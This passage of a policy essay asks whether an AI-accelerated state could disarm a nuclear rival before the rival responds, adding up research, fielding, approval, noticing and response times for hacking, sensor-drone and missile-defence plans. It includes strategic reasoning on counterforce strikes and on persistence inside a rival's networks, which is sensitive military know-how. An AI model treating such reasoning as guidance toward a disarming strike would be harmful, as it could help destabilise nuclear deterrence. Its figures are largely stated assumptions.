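Governments have been more willing to attack nuclear programmes that have not yet produced a weapon. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. The attackers used ordinary bombs and ran little risk of losing a city, so these attacks are better evidence that a state might attack a rival's data centres than that it would try to disarm a nuclear power. In *AI 2027*, the White House has asked the Pentagon for a plan to attack Chinese data centres. But the researchers and executives who argue against a slowdown treat even sabotage of the Chinese project, which would probably take physical strikes, as "extreme and unlikely".

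A future president might be less restrained than American leaders were in 1961, when they expected to remain safe if they waited. A leader who believed that the rival would have the same weapon in two months, and would then use it, might think that waiting was the greater risk. AI might also offer attacks that kill far fewer people than a nuclear strike, such as disabling launchers with hacking or drones, and a president would probably find these easier to order. But such an attack would still risk nuclear retaliation if it failed, and the president would have to rely on tests that could never include the real target.

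The leader could also try to coerce the rival without attacking, but American experience is discouraging here too. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons when the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in June 1948, and its monopoly did not prevent the blockade or end it quickly. A threat based on secret technology also works only if the rival believes it. To convince Moscow that Russian submarines were visible, Washington would have to show that it could find them, perhaps by naming their positions. The Russian navy could then look for the sensors and change its patrols, and Washington would have given up the surprise that its attack depended on.

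## Adding up the times: three worked examples and the common mistakes

All six terms of the test, R + F + G < N + D + A, now have rough ranges, so they can be added up for a particular plan. The table does this for three plans the leader could try: disabling the rival's forces by hacking alone, building a network of sensors and drones that finds submarines and mobile launchers, or building a national missile defence to stop whatever survives a first strike. Each cell gives a low and a high value in months, counted from the day the leader's research begins to accelerate.

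| | Hacking only | Sensors and drones | Missile defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| R, research | 7 to 36 | 18 to 66 | 12 to 36 |
| F, fielding | 0 to 1 | 24 to 48 | 36 to 60 |
| G, the leader's government | 3 to 24 | 3 to 24 | 3 to 24 |
| **Leader's total** | **10 to 61** | **45 to 138** | **51 to 120** |
| The rival's answer | Isolate networks, send commanders orders in advance | Decoys and better concealment | More missiles |
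| N, noticing | 0 to 10 | 6 to 30 | 0 to 12 |
| D, deciding | 1 to 3 | 3 to 6 | 3 to 6 |
| A, acting | 3 to 12 | 12 to 24 | 24 to 60 |
| **Rival's total** | **4 to 25** | **21 to 60** | **27 to 78** |

The fielding times and most of the times for deciding and acting are the earlier estimates. The research times for sensors come from the two fastest rows for a project that is half thinking and half testing, plus five months for AI to reach that speed. The low figure for hacking is for a leader that already has a way into the network, and the high figure adds a year for getting into isolated machines. G ranges from the emergency pace to the quick end of the usual pace. It excludes the decision to strike, which has no set length.

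The rest are assumptions: the research time for missile defence, every value of N, and the rival's times for answering a hacking threat. The high values are not worst cases, because R would be a decade or more in the first two columns if AI only doubled the speed of research.

In every column, a fast rival is ready before a fast leader, by 6, 24 and 24 months, while a slow rival is ready after the leader, by 15, 15 and 27 months. A fast rival is still ready first if the leader overlaps its steps, because the leader's longest step alone takes 7, 24 or 36 months and the fast rival needs only 4, 21 or 27. The terms are unlikely to all fall at the same end of their ranges, so it is more useful to ask which term changes the result.

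### Hacking depends on when the rival starts

A fast leader is ready to attack in month 10. A fast rival needs four months to isolate its nuclear networks and tell its commanders what to do if they lose contact, so it is safe if it starts before month 6. A slow rival needs 15 months and would have to start five months before the leader did. That is possible because public test results already show that AI models are getting better at hacking.

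Waiting is also risky for the leader. Its hackers have to stay inside the rival's networks until everything else is ready, and Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that long-lasting access could lead to detection and perhaps retaliation. If the rival had a 10 per cent chance of finding the hackers each month, they would have about a 73 per cent chance of staying hidden through three months of approvals and about an 8 per cent chance of staying hidden through 24 months.

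British missile submarines carry a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister, which may order retaliation. The captain opens it after concluding that an attack has destroyed the country. A hacker can't alter a paper letter in a submarine's safe, so if Britain is the rival, its total is zero.

Winter-Levy finds it more plausible that hacking would give other attacks time to work. Pimpale estimates that leaders would need at least 15 minutes to assess a warning and order a counterstrike, which is longer than a missile fired from a submarine near the coast would take to arrive. An outage of a few minutes would help an attacker against silos. Against submarines the attacker couldn't find, the outage would have to last until they returned to port, which could take ten weeks.

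### Sensors and drones depend on fielding time

Suppose the leader keeps its research secret, and the rival works out how the new sensors work only a year after the first launches. N is then R plus 12 months. R appears on both sides, so it cancels:

F + G < 12 + D + A

The speed of the research no longer affects the result. With three months for G, the leader needs F to be under 24 months if the rival takes 15 months to decide on and field decoys, and under 39 months if the rival takes 30. The estimate for F is 24 to 48 months, so a one-year delay at a single shipyard could change the answer.

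Secrecy matters more than speed in this example. If the rival's spies found out about the research in month 6, the rival would finish in month 21 or 36, both well before month 45.

A leader could also shorten F by finding new uses for equipment it already has. One possibility is turning Starlink into a constellation of radar satellites, which Pimpale cites as a capability that would lose its value if the other side knew about it. This may not be possible, because the satellites' antennas were designed for communications. If it is, the leader could be ready to search for mobile launchers within weeks of finishing the software, and the rival would see no unusual satellite launches. The leader would still have to build the underwater drones, so a strike on everything would remain about two years away.

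But the rival's countermeasures can be simple. The 80,000 Hours interview mentions netting over roads and recordings of a submarine played through underwater loudspeakers.

### Missile defence depends on how fast the rival adds missiles

A leader can hardly hide thousands of interceptors, so N is close to zero. General Guetlein avoids discussing Golden Dome's design so that adversaries don't get "a heads up", according to MeriTalk's *First Golden Dome Site Is Operational*. But a rival can decide it wants more missiles without knowing the design.

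The result then depends on A. If the rival starts on the day of the announcement and takes three months to decide, it has 48 months to add missiles before a fast leader is ready. If it waits a year and then takes six months to decide, it has 33 months. China's recent silo building took between two and five years, so a build-up at that pace could finish before or after either deadline.

The leader's 51 months may be too short, because they include only 15 months for research and government approval together. President Trump ordered the real system in January 2025, and according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), flight tests of the space-based interceptors begin in 2027. Large production contracts would follow only if the programme office thought a full constellation was feasible.

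Even seconds of deliberation make the system harder to build. In *Space-based Missile Defense*, Wright (2026) calculated the weight of each satellite in a constellation of 2,000 that had to hit missiles while their engines were burning. If the system fired as soon as it could calculate where to aim, each satellite would weigh 855 kilograms. Giving a person 30 seconds to decide would raise that to 2,490 kilograms, because the interceptor would have to fly faster to make up the time. The leader would then have to launch about 5,000 tonnes instead of 1,700.

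### When the rival's answer restarts the leader's clock

So far the leader's task has stayed the same size, but a rival's answer can make it bigger. TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* describes the system that the Congressional Budget Office used for its estimate. It needs 7,800 interceptors in orbit to engage ten missiles launched together, or 780 for each missile. Ten is also the number of launchers that would survive on average if a strike destroyed 95 per cent of 200. (Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Winter-Levy and Lalwani, lists even a 95 per cent effective first strike as a gamble.)

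Suppose the leader plans to build the 7,800 interceptors in 36 months, which is about 217 a month. The rival responds with 100 more launchers.

1. The strike destroys 95 per cent of the new launchers, so five more survive.
2. The leader needs 5 × 780 = 3,900 more interceptors to stop them.
3. At 217 a month, these take another 18 months, and the leader's date moves from month 51 to month 69.

This assumes that each launcher has one missile and that the number of interceptors needed grows in proportion to the number of missiles launched together. Wright's analysis partly supports the second assumption. If the 2,000 satellites are spread evenly, in some places only one of them could reach a missile. An attacker could find those places by tracking the satellites. Putting five satellites at every point instead would take 10,000.

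The leader also has to replace its interceptor satellites, which fall out of orbit after about five years. If it makes 2,600 a year, it can never keep more than 13,000 in orbit, which is enough to stop 16 missiles. A second batch of 100 launchers would bring the survivors to 20. Stopping those would take 15,600 interceptors, so at that rate of production the leader would never have enough.

It could, however, increase production. Keeping 15,600 in orbit takes 3,120 a year, only 20 per cent more than before, and an economy whose robot factories doubled their output every year could manage that easily. Pimpale makes a similar argument about cost. He thinks past arms races ended because both sides found them too expensive, whereas AI would make this one cheaper mainly for the leader. Building more missiles would therefore help the rival for a while and then stop being worth the money. He is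 probably right if AI speeds up the leader's factories as well as its research. If it speeds up only the research, the rival can keep building missiles to raise the number the leader needs in orbit.

A new type of missile would be harder to outbuild. Wright estimates that the defence needs 30 seconds to detect a launch and 15 more to work out where to aim, and must hit the missile at least five seconds before its engines stop. Against a missile that burns for three minutes, an interceptor fired at once has 130 seconds. Defense Department studies found that missiles could be designed to burn out in less than a minute. Against one that burns for 60 seconds, the interceptor would have ten seconds. Even at the acceleration Wright assumes, it would travel only about seven kilometres in that time from its orbit 300 kilometres up. The leader would need a different kind of defence, so R would start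 again. But the rival would probably need several years to develop and build such a missile.

Driving mobile launchers faster, one of Winter-Levy's examples of a low-tech answer, can force the leader into another round of building. Suppose radar satellites pass over every ten minutes. A launcher that drives at 30 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 5 kilometres of where they last detected it, an area of about 79 square kilometres. At 60 kilometres an hour, the area is about 314 square kilometres. To shrink it back to 79, the leader would need a pass every five minutes, and so roughly twice as many satellites. If the first set took 24 months to build and production had not grown, the second set would take another 24.

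### The same case against two different rivals

The table repeats the sensor case for two rivals, one six months behind in AI and one with no advanced AI. In both versions, the leader's research is secret and the leader is ready in month 45.

| | Rival six months behind | Rival without advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Learns how the sensors work | Month 24 | Month 30 |
| Decides | 6 months | 6 months |
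| Fields decoys and concealment | 12 months | 24 months |
| Ready | Month 42 | Month 60 |
| Compared with the leader | 3 months early | 15 months late |

The rival with strong AI discovers how the sensors work in its own laboratories, six months after the leader's research ends in month 18. The rival without strong AI has to work this out from a year of launches and sea trials. I assume that AI halves the time needed to design and make the decoys but doesn't speed up either government's decisions.

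The result reverses if the stronger rival is nine months behind instead of six. On these figures, China, which is about seven months behind, would be only just in time, and a small error in any row would change that.

Russia fits the right-hand column better. Pimpale expects Russia's armed forces to rely on open models several years behind the best. These models would probably not find the leader's method before Russian analysts had worked it out from the launches. Russia's best chance would be to start early, on a general suspicion. If it began work on concealment in month 6, even its slow 30-month programme would finish in month 36.

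### Mistakes that change the answer

Comparing the leader's fastest step with the rival's slowest is a common mistake. The leader might finish its sensor research in 18 months, while a new class of submarine takes about 20 years in peacetime, which suggests a lead of more than 18 years. But the leader also has to build the sensors and get approval, which brings its total to 45 months, and a rival could have decoys ready in 21 months. The reverse mistake is to count a fast response that wouldn't work, such as dispersing launchers in a few days when the leader's sensors can already follow them.

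Another mistake is to assume that weapons production speeds up as much as AI research. Suppose an interceptor takes ten years to design and five to build in quantity, and AI makes research 25 times faster. Only the design gets faster, so the total falls to nearly five and a half years, not the seven months or so you would get by dividing all 15 years by 25.

Both sides' times have to be counted from the same day. In the sensor case, a slow rival notices in month 30 and is ready in month 60, 15 months after the leader. If someone counts the leader's 45 months from the start of its programme but the rival's 30 months from the day it notices, the rival seems to finish 15 months before the leader.

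This mistake is easy to make with published estimates. Pimpale gives a breakout time of two to five years, counted from when a country's AI lead is large enough. If that lead took two years to open up and the rival began building missiles at the start of those two years, the rival will have had four to seven years to prepare by the time of breakout.

A weapon has to be tested after it is built before it is usable. General Guetlein expects Golden Dome to have an operational capability in the summer of 2028. If the space-based interceptors flew one test a month from January 2027 and never missed, they would reach thirty successes in June 2029, which would support a claim of only about 90 per cent reliability. In the missile defence example, adding 30 months of testing after construction moves the fast leader from month 51 to month 81, later than even the slow rival.

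The American Institute of Physics reported on a Congressional Budget Office paper that called an earlier US missile defence plan "an extreme example of production overlapping development". The paper described advantages of a more traditional 13-year schedule, which would leave more time to develop ways of telling decoys from real warheads.

A rival may also act before it has proof. In the sensor case, a rival that waited until the network worked in month 45 would need until month 60 or 75 to respond. If it acted on a suspicion before month 15, even a slow response would be in time. Pimpale notes that the Soviet Union greatly expanded its warhead stockpile in the 1980s in response to American work on missile defence, although the United States never built the space-based shield it was planning.

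Sceptics also make a mistake when they treat peacetime buying, or the current pace of AI progress, as a fixed limit. If AI only doubles the speed of thinking, the sensor research takes 15 years. Fielding takes another seven, as it did for the Navy's seabed arrays, and approvals take four, for a total of 26 years. In the fast case, the same network takes less than four years.

Past experience is a poor guide to the maximum speed. FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) lists North Korea's hydrogen bomb and its warheads small enough for mobile missiles among developments that came faster than most American groups had expected. AI can change quickly too, as the rise in Claude's share of Anthropic's research showed. But a sceptic who uses emergency figures for the leader has to use them for the rival too, and the rival could then field a new missile submarine in three or four years instead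 of 20.
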